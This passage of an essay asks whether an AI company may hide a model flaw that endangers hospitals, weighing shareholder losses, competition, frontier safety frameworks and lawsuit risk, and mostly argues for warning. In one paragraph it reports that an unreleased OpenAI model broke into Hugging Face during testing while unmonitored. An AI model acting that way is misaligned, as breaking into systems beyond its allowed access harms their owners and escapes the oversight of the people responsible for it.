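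A warning about the shared flaw might cost the firm that gives it $1 billion, and the fairest split would be for all ten firms to pay $100 million each. If only one other firm is willing to help, the reasoning about Alice implies that this firm must offer $500 million before it can blame the discoverer for keeping quiet. Barry and Øverland think that when several people could have saved a child and none did, it may be permissible to make one of them bear the whole cost, and that this person could then seek repayment from the rest. The discoverer could likewise warn the hospitals first and ask the other nine firms for their shares afterwards.

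## Whether losses spread over many people make a large sacrifice

The invented firm expects a warning to lower its share price by 2 per cent, which would cost its shareholders $16 billion in total, though no single shareholder bears all of that loss. Anyone who thinks the firm's losses count because shareholders bear them has to decide whether to measure the sacrifice by the total or by what each shareholder loses.

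### What each holder loses

Institutions own most of the shares in many companies, but Mejia points out that the ultimate investor is typically an ordinary person. When Friedman published his article in 1970, households directly owned 80 per cent of publicly traded shares. *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales 2017) puts the later figure at 27 per cent, with institutions holding 60 per cent. A typical investor in the firm might therefore be someone who holds its shares through a retirement fund and doesn't know most of the companies in that fund.

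| Holder | Shares in the firm | Loss from a 2% fall | Shares after the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saver with $100,000, 1% of it in the firm | $1,000 | $20 | $980 |
| Employee | $2 million | $40,000 | $1.96 million |
| Founder | $10 billion | $200 million | $9.8 billion |

The saver loses less than it might cost to replace shoes muddied while rescuing a drowning child. If that expense would not justify letting the child drown, her smaller loss can hardly justify refusing to protect hospital patients.

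Barry and Øverland measure cost in welfare. The founder loses ten million times as much money as the saver, but it is hard to think of anything $10 billion would add to a person's life that $9.8 billion would not.

The employee has the strongest case of the three, since the $40,000 she loses might have paid for a year or two of a child's education. But she keeps 98 per cent of her shares, whereas Bob would have lost most of his savings if he had clicked to pay for his neighbour's operation. Her loss probably counts as moderate when the alternative is that patients die.

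If the warning bankrupted the firm and made its shares worthless, the saver would lose $1,000, or 1 per cent of her savings, while the employee might lose her job and nearly everything she had saved. The employee's excuse would then be much like that of Bob, the owner of the Bugatti, and perhaps better, because employees of private firms often cannot sell their shares when they like. So a shareholder could have a personal excuse, but only if the warning would ruin or nearly ruin the firm and the shareholder had most of their money in it.

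Silence may also just move the loss to other people. If the hazard becomes public a year later, people who bought shares in the meantime will have paid too much, and they bear the loss instead of the people who sold to them. A manager who keeps quiet to protect savers would then protect some savers at the expense of others.

### Whether the complaints add up

A manager might accept all this but reply that the firm has many shareholders. If savers like the one in the table owned the whole firm, 800 million of them would lose $20 each, a total of $16 billion.

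But as Berkey argues, no single person bears the combined loss. The duty would cost each of 800 million people $20, and none of them can say that $20 is too much.

A well-known example from Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* supports this. A technician called Jones is trapped in a television transmitter room and is receiving painful electric shocks. Freeing him would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we must free him at once, however many people are watching, because no viewer's complaint is nearly as strong as his.

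The best case for adding up complaints starts from wrongs made up of many small losses. Suppose a hacker steals $20 from each of 800 million bank accounts. No victim loses much, but it would be absurd to treat this as petty theft. Governments add up small losses too. They allow traffic to move at speeds that predictably kill some people, partly because slower traffic would make everyone else's daily trips a little longer.

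These examples show that losses add up, but not that individual people's complaints do. The hacker has done great harm in total, but no account holder could claim to have suffered a grave loss. Similarly, the $16 billion is relevant to whether the warning does more good than harm, but it does not show that the warning requires too large a sacrifice from any one person.

The difference shows up in Scheffler's formula. Suppose that everyone may count their own losses ten times over. If one person owned the whole firm, that person could refuse to warn unless the warning brought other people more than $160 billion worth of benefit. The saver may multiply only her own $20. Other shareholders' losses count at their ordinary value, so she could refuse only if the benefit was no more than

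$16 billion − $20 + (10 × $20) = $16 billion + $180.

Her prerogative adds $180 to what the warning must achieve. The same calculation gives $17.8 billion for the founder. Dividing the firm among many owners does not change the total loss, but it removes nearly all of the extra protection a sole owner could claim.

Collins considers a subtler way of combining complaints, in which the connections between many people's complaints from a common source might form a further complaint that belongs to the group. Her example is Sweden giving the vote to foreigners whom its laws affect, where the same change in laws and norms would burden many citizens. A fall in the share price is also a common source. But Collins argues that a burden on members differs from a burden on the group, because even if every Swede stopped caring about the change, it could still frustrate the state's own aim of preserving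 a sense of community. And even if shareholders' complaints are connected in this way, each still concerns a loss of $20.

Berkey also sets members' complaints aside because they will never be in proportion to the good a collective can do. Collins notes that Berkey is taking a side in a dispute about when a duty is too demanding. Some people think it is too demanding when the sacrifice is too large for the good it achieves, while others think no duty may push anyone below a certain floor, whatever the good. The saver is nowhere near any such floor, but an employee who lost her job and her savings might be.

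Refusing to add up complaints has a drawback, because it applies to victims as well as shareholders. If the flaw exposed 100 million people to a loss of $5 each, none of them would face grave harm, so there would be no duty of easy rescue. The decision would then depend on totals, and $500 million of harm is much less than $16 billion.

Adding up losses could even count against warning the hospitals. Suppose that society will spend up to $10 million to prevent one death. At that rate, $16 billion equals 1,600 lives, so a manager who added everything up might stay silent if the attacks would kill only fifty patients. Someone who agrees with Scanlon about Jones will reject that way of deciding. But a manager who adds up losses must also add up gains, and $16 billion is the loss on one company's shares, not the loss to everyone.

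### Employees and customers

A warning could cost some people far more than $20. The firm might lay off staff when sales fall, and some customers may depend heavily on its models.

Collins argues that harm to the private lives of an organisation's own members is a third-party cost. She imagines a charity whose only goal is justice and whose staff work so hard that they have no leisure. This may be too much to ask of the staff, but the charity itself has no complaint, since their work serves its goal. Their exhaustion might still cancel the charity's duty. If my keeping a promise to a friend would make you suffer greatly, your suffering may release me from the promise, but not because keeping it is too much to ask of me.

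One objection is that employees are not outsiders, because a company can warn people only through its employees. Collins replies by separating the part of a person's life that belongs to the organisation from the private part that bears the loss, an idea she takes from the philosopher Carol Rovane. This seems artificial, since the woman who drafts the warning is the same woman who can't pay her rent after the layoffs. Collins grants that someone could try to divide an individual's private life in the same way, and that the issue needs more discussion. But her conclusion does not depend on this division, because the lost wages are the employee's loss and not the company's, whichever part of her life they belong to.

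Whose loss it is matters because a firm can often prevent or repay a third party's loss out of its own money. Suppose the invented firm would respond to lower sales by laying off 400 people with average pay of $200,000. Giving each of them a year's pay would cost $80 million, or 0.2 per cent of its revenue. The firm could also keep them on and accept a lower profit. A firm that could do either can't cite its employees' hardship as a reason to leave hospitals in danger.

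The argument is stronger when the firm has no money left to compensate the people who bear the losses, or when money would not repair the loss. An employee whose right to live in the country depends on the job might have to leave, along with children who have grown up there. Such losses deserve weight, but they are much less serious than death. Under Barry and Øverland's test of what an outsider should prevent, the patients would take priority unless a great many families were affected.

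Much of the possible harm to customers comes from withdrawing the model, which is a separate decision from warning people about it. A blind customer who uses the model to read her post loses nothing when the firm tells hospitals about a flaw, but she could lose a lot of independence if the firm switches the model off. A clinic that uses it to pick out urgent scans might miss some if the model were withdrawn suddenly, and patients could die. That harm is as grave as the one the firm is trying to prevent, so it could justify giving the clinic time to find a replacement or keeping a restricted version running. It would not justify hiding the flaw from the clinic, which needs to know about it to protect itself.

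The founder would also have a better argument if she had planned to give the $200 million to charities that prevent malaria, because the warning might then lead to many deaths. This is a serious point, but it concerns harm to third parties rather than a sacrifice of hers. It also depends on her really giving the money away, and she could still donate the same amount from her remaining $9.8 billion.

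### Investors who own the whole market

The saver owns shares in many other companies, and an attack on hospitals could hurt some of them, such as insurers and medical suppliers. Hart and Zingales (2022) observe in *The New Corporate Governance* that investors with diversified portfolios want the total value of what they own to rise, which may not be the same as maximising the value of any one company. In their example, Costco profits from using antibiotics to raise chickens, but this contributes to antibiotic resistance, which can reduce the profits of other companies that its shareholders own.

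The idea has become more important as index funds have grown. *Controlling Externalities* (2021) describes a rapidly growing body of scholarship, according to which a handful of these funds are coming close to being "universal owners", with a stake in nearly everything.

If the saver's portfolio mirrors the whole market, the firm makes up 1 per cent of a market worth $80 trillion. She gains overall if the warning saves the other companies more than $16 billion, about 0.02 per cent of their value. Some of the firm's lost business will also go to rivals that she partly owns.

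This is a weaker case for warning than it sounds. If silence carries a one in ten chance of an attack, the attack would have to cost other companies $160 billion before the saver gained on average from a warning. If rivals' shares rose by $10 billion as customers moved to them, it would still have to cost $60 billion. An attack on hospitals might kill many people but cost companies much less than that, because patients' deaths have little effect on share prices.

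### What shareholders care about besides money

Hart and Zingales's second argument does not depend on the saver making a profit. They argue that shareholders already pay extra for things like fair trade coffee because they care about others, so companies should maximise shareholders' welfare, including what they care about, and not just the market value of their shares.

Their later article works this out for a vote on Costco's antibiotics. Each shareholder gives some weight, λ, to the welfare of other people, where 0 means none and 1 means as much as to their own. Suppose that giving up antibiotics costs the company 120 and benefits the public by 180. With three equal shareholders, each loses 40 and the other two lose 80 between them, so a shareholder votes for the change if

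−40 + λ(180 − 80) > 0,

which means that λ must be more than 0.4. With a hundred equal shareholders, each loses only 1.2, and the condition becomes

−1.2 + λ(180 − 118.8) > 0.

Now λ only needs to exceed about 0.02. As stakes shrink further, anyone who cares about other people at all will vote for the change. But fellow shareholders' losses still count in full. If the public benefit were only 100, nobody would vote for the change, because it would do more harm than good.

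This is Scheffler's formula in another form, since someone who counts their own losses ten times has a λ of one tenth. But Hart and Zingales had used a different model in 2017, in which shareholders feel responsible only for a share of the harm equal to their share of the company. Someone who owns 1 per cent of the shares counts 1 per cent of the damage, so the size of the stake cancels out.

The two models lead to very different conclusions about the invented firm. Suppose the warning costs shareholders $16 billion and is worth $20 billion to everyone else.

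| Holder | λ needed to favour the warning, 2022 model | λ needed, 2017 model |
|---|---|---|
| Saver | 0.000000005 | 0.8 |
| Employee | 0.00001 | 0.8 |
| Founder | 0.05 | 0.8 |

Hart and Zingales chose the earlier model so that concern for others would not overwhelm a small shareholder's interest in profit. That model may well describe investors better, since many decent people hold tobacco shares untroubled. But the later model is a more convincing account of what shareholders ought to accept. If one saver's vote decided whether the hospitals got a warning, owning only a few shares would not make the patients any safer.

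Friedman would object that a majority who vote for a costly warning are taxing the minority who want profit. Hart and Zingales reply that neither choice is neutral, because a company that puts profit first burdens the shareholders who would rather have prevented the harm.

### When the argument fails

The argument from shareholder welfare doesn't apply to every good cause. Hart and Zingales agree with Friedman that profit is the right goal when shareholders can do the good themselves just as well, as with most gifts to charity. It is also the right goal when the law already makes companies pay for the harm they cause, or when shareholders care only about money. They accept that profit may be the best available compromise when shareholders' moral views differ too much for a vote to settle anything.

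Shareholders cannot do the good themselves when the hazard is a secret. Hart and Zingales give the similar case of DuPont, which in 1984 chose not to incinerate the toxic chemical PFOA and went on polluting the Ohio River with it. Its shareholders had no easy way to undo that. Shareholders are also less likely to disagree morally about warning of a hazard than about selling abortion pills, another of Hart and Zingales's examples, since hardly anyone wants hospitals to be attacked.

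Voting is a bigger difficulty, since a vote on a particular warning would give the secret away. Hart and Zingales suggest index funds with fixed rules, such as one that backs any climate proposal costing less than $100 per ton of carbon dioxide avoided. A fund could similarly promise to support any warning that costs less than a stated amount per death it is likely to prevent. Most large fund managers currently promise their clients to pursue financial value, which makes it hard for them to vote for anything else.

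The purely financial argument fails for anyone whose money is concentrated in the firm, including the employee and the founder. It can also fail for the saver. Suppose 30 per cent of her savings are in companies that depend on AI, and the warning reduces confidence in all of them, so their shares fall by 1 per cent. She would lose $300, fifteen times her loss in the original example. Hart and Zingales mention the related danger that investors who own a whole industry may want its companies to compete less. The same investors might prefer every AI firm to keep quiet about a flaw that all their models share.

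Diversified investors also cannot rely on the courts to make a company's directors consider the investors' other holdings. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed a shareholder's claim that Meta's directors owed duties to shareholders as diversified investors. The law firm Kramer Levin, in *Court Dismisses Stockholder Suit Against Meta*, explains that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that one company and need not protect their investments in others. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) calls the result unsurprising but raises the concern that the opinion's broad wording casts doubt on what boards may choose to do. The saver therefore could not expect to win a lawsuit against the invented firm because its silence had damaged her other shares.

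## Whether losing ground to competitors excuses silence

The invented firm expects to lose $2 billion in sales by warning the hospitals, and $1.5 billion of that will go to its rivals. A manager who can accept a 2 per cent fall in the share price may find this harder. Customers who leave may never come back, and the rivals can spend the money on better models. It also seems unfair that companies which hide their own hazards should profit from the firm's honesty.

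### Sales that move to a rival

Most of this loss is a transfer, meaning that one party loses what another gains and society as a whole loses little or nothing. If the firm loses 40 cents of profit on each dollar of lost sales, losing $1.5 billion in sales reduces its profit by $0.6 billion. Rivals with the same costs gain $0.6 billion. If rivals spend 70 cents to serve each dollar of sales where the firm spent 60, they gain only $0.45 billion. The other $0.15 billion is a loss to society because it pays for extra chips and electricity.

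Customers who preferred the firm's product may also lose something by switching to a rival, but that depends on what the product is worth to them once they know about the flaw. Suppose an accountancy practice pays $100 for the firm's model, which it valued at $130 before it learned of the flaw and values at $110 now. A rival's model also costs $100 and is worth $120 to the practice, so switching makes it $10 better off. Without the warning, the practice would not have known this, because switching would have seemed to make it $10 worse off.

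The practice does lose $10 if it misunderstands the warning and leaves over a flaw that doesn't affect its work. If customers who make that mistake account for $0.3 billion of the lost sales and all go to rivals, they lose $30 million in total. They may also have to rewrite software and retrain staff. The firm can reduce these losses by saying clearly whom the flaw affects.

A loss can matter to the loser even when someone else gains as much. A woman who stops on her way to a job interview to pull a child out of a pond may lose the job to another candidate, and with it the career she wanted, even though society loses very little. So even if a firm's loss is only a transfer to its competitors, we still have to ask whether the firm may give its own losses extra weight.

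Scheffler's formula, *M* × *c* ≥ *b*, shows what depends on this. Here *b*, the gain to everyone else, includes the rivals' gain. Let *h* be the value of the warning to the hospitals and their patients, in billions of dollars. Counting only the sales that move to rivals with the same costs, the firm may keep quiet if

*M* × 0.6 ≥ 0.6 + *h*.

If *M* is ten, the firm may keep quiet as long as *h* is no more than $5.4 billion. But if Berkey and Collins are right that companies have no personal prerogative, *M* is one, and the firm may not keep quiet for any positive *h*. Sales that simply move to a rival would then never justify silence.

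### What competition permits

In *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014), the philosopher Joseph Heath partly accepts the view that business has its own rules and that a firm may protect its market share in ways that would be wrong between neighbours. A shop may cut its prices knowing that this will ruin the shop next door. Heath compares business to competitive sport, where players may try to beat one another because the contest produces something worthwhile. Competition over price and quality gives people more of what they want for less.

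But this justifies only the kind of competition that has those results. Heath thinks firms should not profit from their customers' ignorance or from pushing costs onto outsiders, even where the law would let them. By staying silent, the invented firm would do both. Hospitals that buy its model don't know about the flaw, and patients would suffer from attacks on a product they never bought. If customers switch products because they learn something true, competition is working as it should.

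A manager could reply that real markets are rougher than this, and that a firm that follows the rules will lose to competitors that break them.

### The complaint that rivals are not doing their part

Suppose every frontier AI firm has hazards of its own. If all of them gave warnings, customers would have little reason to switch, and the invented firm would lose only $1 billion, half from customers who stop using such models and half in legal costs. Because its rivals keep quiet, it alone looks dangerous, and warning costs it $2.5 billion.

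Liam Murphy's work on fairness seems to support the firm here. Murphy had in mind people who give their share to the poor and are then told to make up for those who give nothing. He proposed a "compliance condition", under which the demands on someone who complies "should not exceed what they would be under full compliance". Applied to warnings, the condition would require the firm to bear $1 billion and no more. The firm can't issue only two fifths of a warning, so it could keep quiet unless it found a cheaper way to reach the hospitals.

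Barry and Øverland reply that this confuses two questions. It may be unfair for some potential rescuers to leave the work to others, but that is a matter between the rescuers. How much each must bear depends on the cost to that rescuer and on the victim's needs, which are the same however the others behave. Barry and Øverland call the unfairness "orthogonal" to the required cost. If rivals were honest, the warning would be cheaper for the firm, but the most it could be required to bear would not change. A firm that must bear up to $3 billion to protect the hospitals has to pay the $2.5 billion even if its rivals are dishonest.

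They also point out that Murphy's condition gives no relief to a rescuer who is alone. A firm with no competitors might therefore have to bear far more than a firm with ten silent ones, even though the hospitals would be in the same danger. Now suppose two children are drowning in the pond and two adults are nearby, but one adult walks away. If both had done their duty, each would have saved one child. Murphy's condition seems to let the remaining adult go home after saving one, which few people would accept.

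Murphy's condition probably does not cover the hypothetical firm. Murphy meant it to limit beneficence, and this firm released the model that threatens the hospitals. Its rivals are hiding other hazards, which puts an honest firm at a greater disadvantage, but they are not refusing to help these hospitals, because nobody else has noticed the flaw.

The firm has a legitimate complaint against its rivals. Companies that profit from its honesty have little standing to blame it for hesitating, and it could reasonably ask them to share the cost or ask a government to make them all disclose. But the patients have treated nobody unfairly, so they should not be left at risk because the rivals stay silent.

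A firm might instead say that acting alone would be pointless. Robert Goodin argues in *Excused by the Unwillingness of Others?* (2012) that others' unwillingness excuses only people who would do their own part if the others did theirs. Suppose it takes four people to lift a car off an injured cyclist, and none of them is willing. Each can truthfully say that lifting alone would achieve nothing, and if that were enough of an excuse, nobody would be to blame.

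A firm can warn hospitals of a hazard without its rivals' cooperation, so their refusal to cooperate doesn't excuse its silence. That excuse could apply to a plan for all frontier firms to disclose their hazards on the same day, so that no firm stands out. A firm that blames its rivals for the failure of such a plan should be able to show that it offered to take part, although joint action can lead to antitrust suits.

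### The argument for keeping a careful firm in front

The best argument for staying silent to avoid losing ground to competitors appeals to everyone's safety. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, Anthropic fears that if one developer paused to add safeguards while the rest carried on without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and more careful companies could no longer do safety research. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

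On this view, a careful firm's lead is a public good because it protects everyone, including people who never buy the firm's products. Losing the lead would harm third parties, so the argument doesn't depend on companies having a personal prerogative or on shareholders suffering much.

Anthropic cites the risk of losing ground to competitors to explain why it won't promise to pause alone. It does not use this argument to defend hiding a hazard, and it concedes that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". Defending silence this way would require several further premises.

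| Premise | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The firm is more careful than the rivals that would gain | Outside reviewers find its safeguards clearly better than theirs |
| The warning would cost it much of its lead | Firms that gave similar warnings fell behind and stayed behind |
| Its lead makes other people safer | Rivals and governments copy its safeguards because it is ahead |
| It can't protect both its lead and the hospitals | Private or joint warnings have failed, or clearly would |
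| The safety lost would outweigh the harm from silence | Credible estimates of both, from people outside the firm |

A firm's belief that it is careful is poor evidence that it is. During testing in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. A company can make a mistake like that while sincerely believing it is careful. A firm that hides a danger to hospitals to keep its customers also gives outsiders a new reason to doubt that it is more careful than its rivals. It might still be better than they are, but by less than its managers think.

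The same episode offers some evidence about whether caution makes a leading firm lose ground. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the company's latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold. New monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covered, and OpenAI said that its security work had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* set out the safeguards with which it would release its next model, Astra. OpenAI therefore slowed down, told its competitors so, and still went ahead with the model, though one case can't establish much and a delay is not a warning to customers.

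There is better evidence that safety practices spread. Anthropic published its safety policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. Google DeepMind became the third frontier company with a safety framework in May 2024, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says that such frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. In 2023 most people thought OpenAI's GPT-4 was the strongest model, so Anthropic's influence did not depend on having the strongest model. A firm might have as much influence by being the first to warn openly about its own product.

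The premise about size is the hardest to test. Suppose silence would lead to the deaths of fifty patients. Suppose also that AI could one day cause a catastrophe that would kill ten million people, and that the firm's position lowers the chance of this by one in ten thousand. Its position then saves, on average,

10,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 1,000 lives.

If the firm loses 5 per cent of its revenue and this removes 5 per cent of the protection, the warning leads to 50 deaths, as many as silence does. The warning leads to 500 deaths if the firm's position lowers the risk by one in a thousand, and to five if it lowers the risk by one in a hundred thousand. Nobody knows which figure is closest, and most of the people who would have to estimate it work for the firm.

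The calculation also leaves out how a warning would affect the larger risk. Governments and other developers learn from such warnings, so one might prevent more deaths in a future catastrophe than the firm's lost revenue would cause. And a firm that believed the figure of one in a thousand could justify hiding any flaw expected to kill fewer than 500 people, whenever disclosure would cost it 5 per cent of its revenue. Its caution would then be a poor reason to trust it with everyone's safety.

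The argument is stronger if the warning would destroy the firm and its rivals really are reckless. Even then, the firm would first have to consider telling the hospitals privately, which would protect many of the patients and give rivals much less to exploit.

### What the companies' safety frameworks allow

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a framework that describes which dangerous capabilities they test for and which safeguards they will apply. OpenAI added a clause about competitors in April 2025. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under the clause in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then change the safeguards it requires "in that capability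 area", but only on these conditions:

- It judges that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- It will "publicly acknowledge that we are making the adjustment".
- It keeps its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer", and shares information to support this claim.

Rivals can affect OpenAI's decisions even without this clause. Its safety advisory group must consider the risk that other companies' models already pose when it judges whether safeguards are good enough. If several rivals have released equally dangerous models, one more release may seem to add little risk.

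In May 2026 OpenAI also published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European law. The new framework has no clause that lets OpenAI lower its safeguards because a competitor has lowered its own, and it says that the Preparedness Framework remains in use. OpenAI said in August that it would revise the Preparedness Framework, but it was still applying the April 2025 version when it assessed Astra in September.

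In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. A footnote let the company lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, but Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate.

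Version 3.0, from February 2026, made dependence on rivals part of the main policy. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of competitors from its more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, about which it says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic's policy page listed version 3.4, from July, as current on 2 December 2026. An appendix to that version contains three commitments that depend on competitors, mostly concerning "highly capable" models, which roughly means models that could take over the work of Anthropic's own researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

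| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clearly no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until Anthropic no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
| All competitors that have or will soon have such a model can make strong arguments that it is safe | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it does |
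| One competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

These are close to what Goodin asks for, since Anthropic says in advance what it will do if others do their part. They leave out the case that worries people most, in which a careless competitor is close behind. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the table doesn't cover. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it has broken its commitments. Some ask why any other company should make a promise that Anthropic can't. If other developers reason the same way, the change could weaken the influence that the careful-leader argument depends on.

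It is less clear how far Google DeepMind's commitments depend on its rivals. In version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from February 2025, the company said that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. The introduction to version 3.1, from April 2026, calls the protocols the company's "current understanding of and approach for" anticipating and addressing severe risks. That wording commits the company to very little, whether or not its rivals are careful.

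None of these competitor clauses permits a company to hide a hazard. OpenAI may lower its safeguards only if it says so publicly. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks "in absolute terms", even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. If the risk from the whole industry is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by comparing itself with competitors, it must also describe what it did to raise public awareness of the danger. When that comparison plays a major role in the decision, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report.

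Google DeepMind's framework seems to support the same conclusion. ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework* describes a qualified commitment to inform governments when a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety.

The frameworks cover only very serious harm, however. OpenAI's legal framework covers risks such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, in one incident. An attack that killed exactly 50 patients and did less than $1 billion in damage would fall just below the threshold, but the moral duty to warn of it would hardly be weaker.

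### Warning of a hazard without revealing trade secrets

A firm may also fear that an honest warning would give its rivals valuable technical knowledge. A trade secret is information that is worth money because competitors don't have it, such as an efficient way to train a model. A firm can't make a trade secret secret again after disclosing it, and it has a better claim to protect one than to protect sales that depend on customers not knowing about a flaw.

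Hospitals rarely need information that would help a competitor build a better model. They need to know which systems are exposed, what an attack looks like, how urgent the danger is and how to protect themselves. Suppose a flaw comes from a training method worth $3 billion to a rival. The firm can tell hospitals to close a particular connection without explaining the method, so the $3 billion is not a cost of warning them. A useful test is whether the information would mainly help a competitor build a better model or mainly help the people in danger avoid harm.

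OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks already distinguish, roughly, between judgements about a danger and the design of the model. OpenAI may redact or summarise its published safety findings to protect intellectual property or safety. Anthropic may leave trade secrets out of its public risk reports, but it must disclose that it has done so and aims to give a brief reason. Its outside reviewers must keep details such as a model's architecture, cost and size confidential, but they may still publish their concerns about the risk, including whether they think the omissions matter. A firm should therefore be able to publish a useful judgement about a danger without publishing the model's design.

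Sometimes a firm can't easily warn of a hazard without revealing a secret. If it warns that a model can find a certain kind of flaw in hospital software, rivals learn that this is possible, and perhaps roughly how to do it. Attackers may learn the same. The firm could then give the details to a government security agency under a duty of confidentiality and send the hospitals only the instructions for protecting their systems. If even that would reveal a secret, the loss counts as a real cost, and the firm has to weigh it against the possible harm to patients.

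### Who should warn when several firms know

So far only the invented firm has known about the flaw. If several firms know, each might wait for another to lose customers by speaking first. A distinction in Collins's *When Does ‘Can’ imply ‘Ought’?* helps here. She calls anyone who has a duty under her assistance principle *well placed*. Someone who could help by giving up no more than anyone else would is *best placed* and has a stronger duty, which takes a weightier reason to override.

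She explains the difference by what she calls ideal-relative sacrifice. Suppose you are wearing cheap gumboots and I am wearing expensive high heels, and either of us could wade in to save a child. If I go in when you would have, my rescue replaces a better one. That gives me less reason to go in, although the child needs saving just as much.

Suppose three companies know about the flaw: the firm that made the model, a rival that found it while testing the model, and a security company the rival hired. Collins also counts the hospitals' costs. The maker can tell hospitals exactly which connection to close, while the others can only advise them to take more of their systems offline.

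| Company | Its own cost | Cost to hospitals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker of the model | $2.5 billion | $0.1 billion | $2.6 billion |
| Rival | $0.05 billion | $0.4 billion | $0.45 billion |
| Security company | $0.01 billion | $0.6 billion | $0.61 billion |

On these figures, the rival is best placed to warn, although the security company would lose less itself. The maker comes last because it has the most customers to lose, so the company that created the danger seems to have the weakest duty to warn of it. One answer is that Collins's principle covers only duties to assist, and the maker has a further duty because it released the model.

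The answer changes under her baseline, which is what would happen if the maker did nothing. If the rival is going to warn the hospitals anyway, customers will learn about the flaw and the maker will lose most of the $2.5 billion whatever it does. Its own warning might then cost only another $0.1 billion, or even save money by showing customers that it can be trusted. Adding the hospitals' costs brings the total to $0.2 billion, which makes the maker best placed to warn them. The rival could therefore tell the maker what it has found and that it will warn the hospitals itself in, say, three days. Hospitals may also take the maker's warning more seriously, since one from a competitor can look like advertising.

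A firm isn't excused from warning of a hazard merely because someone else is better placed to do it. In a rescue, my attempt displaces your better one only if you would have made it. Likewise, if the rival knows that the maker will say nothing, the rival's warning won't displace a better one, so it has no reason to hold back. A short wait may be sensible if the maker has promised to act and the danger isn't immediate. After that, the rival should warn the hospitals, even if its instructions are less precise than the maker's would be.

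## Whether the risk of lawsuits and penalties excuses silence

Lawyers often advise a company to say as little as possible about a fault in its product, because anything it says may help somebody sue. The hypothetical firm expects lawsuits to cost it $0.5 billion if it warns the hospitals. Legal costs differ from lost sales because some of the money may already belong to the people who would sue.

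Suppose several hospitals have already suffered attacks that nobody has traced to the model, and the firm skipped a safety test that would have revealed the flaw. Its lawyers break down the $0.5 billion as follows.

| Expected legal cost | Amount | Does the firm owe it even if it never warns? |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for the hospitals already attacked | $280 million | Yes |
| Compensation for investors whom the firm told that the model was safe | $70 million | Yes |
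| Damages to a customer whose confidential records the warning reveals | $30 million | No |
| Defence against claims that fail | $120 million | No |

### Paying for harm already done

The hospitals have not claimed their $280 million because they don't know that the model was involved. This could easily happen. According to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), if a criminal uses AI to steal a woman's bank login, she may never learn that AI played any part, let alone whose AI it was.

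If there is a one in five chance that the hospitals will find out anyway, the firm can expect to pay them $56 million if it stays silent, and warning them costs it another $224 million. By Collins's method this is a real loss, but the money goes to people who have a right to it, much as when the poor thief returns the stolen goods. A firm that cites this loss as an excuse would leave the hospitals in danger so that it can also avoid compensating them.

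The firm might reply that it doesn't know whether it owes anything, and American law is unsettled on this question. Van der Merwe and his co-authors find little if any case law on companies that develop general-purpose models. Much depends on whether a court thinks the developer could have foreseen the misuse of its model. Some courts have heard claims that manufacturers failed to guard against misuse of their products, while others have protected gun makers from such claims.

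This uncertainty is a good reason for the firm to contest the claims, but not to prevent anyone from making them. The firm will pay what it owed if it loses in court, and only the cost of its defence if it wins.

Liability without fault is a harder case. People who store explosives in a populated area may have to pay for any damage however careful they were. A court could conceivably treat frontier AI the same way, although courts seldom extend this rule to new activities. It would be unfair to compare a careful firm to a thief, but the hospitals would still have a legal right to compensation, and the firm has profited from the activity that harmed them.

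Investor lawsuits are similar. Shareholders often sue when a company announces bad news and its share price falls, but their claim rests on the firm's earlier assurance that the model was safe. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that pure silence does not breach the main rule against misleading investors, though a half-truth can. Silence after such an assurance also makes the claim larger, because more people buy shares at too high a price. If this adds $10 million a month, a $70 million claim would grow to $190 million after a year.

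### Liability that the warning creates

The $30 million is different because the firm will owe it only if it gives the warning, so it counts as a cost of warning on any of the baselines. The firm might owe it, for example, because it found the flaw in a customer's confidential records and can't explain the danger without revealing some of them. It seems unfair for the law to make a company pay for preventing deaths.

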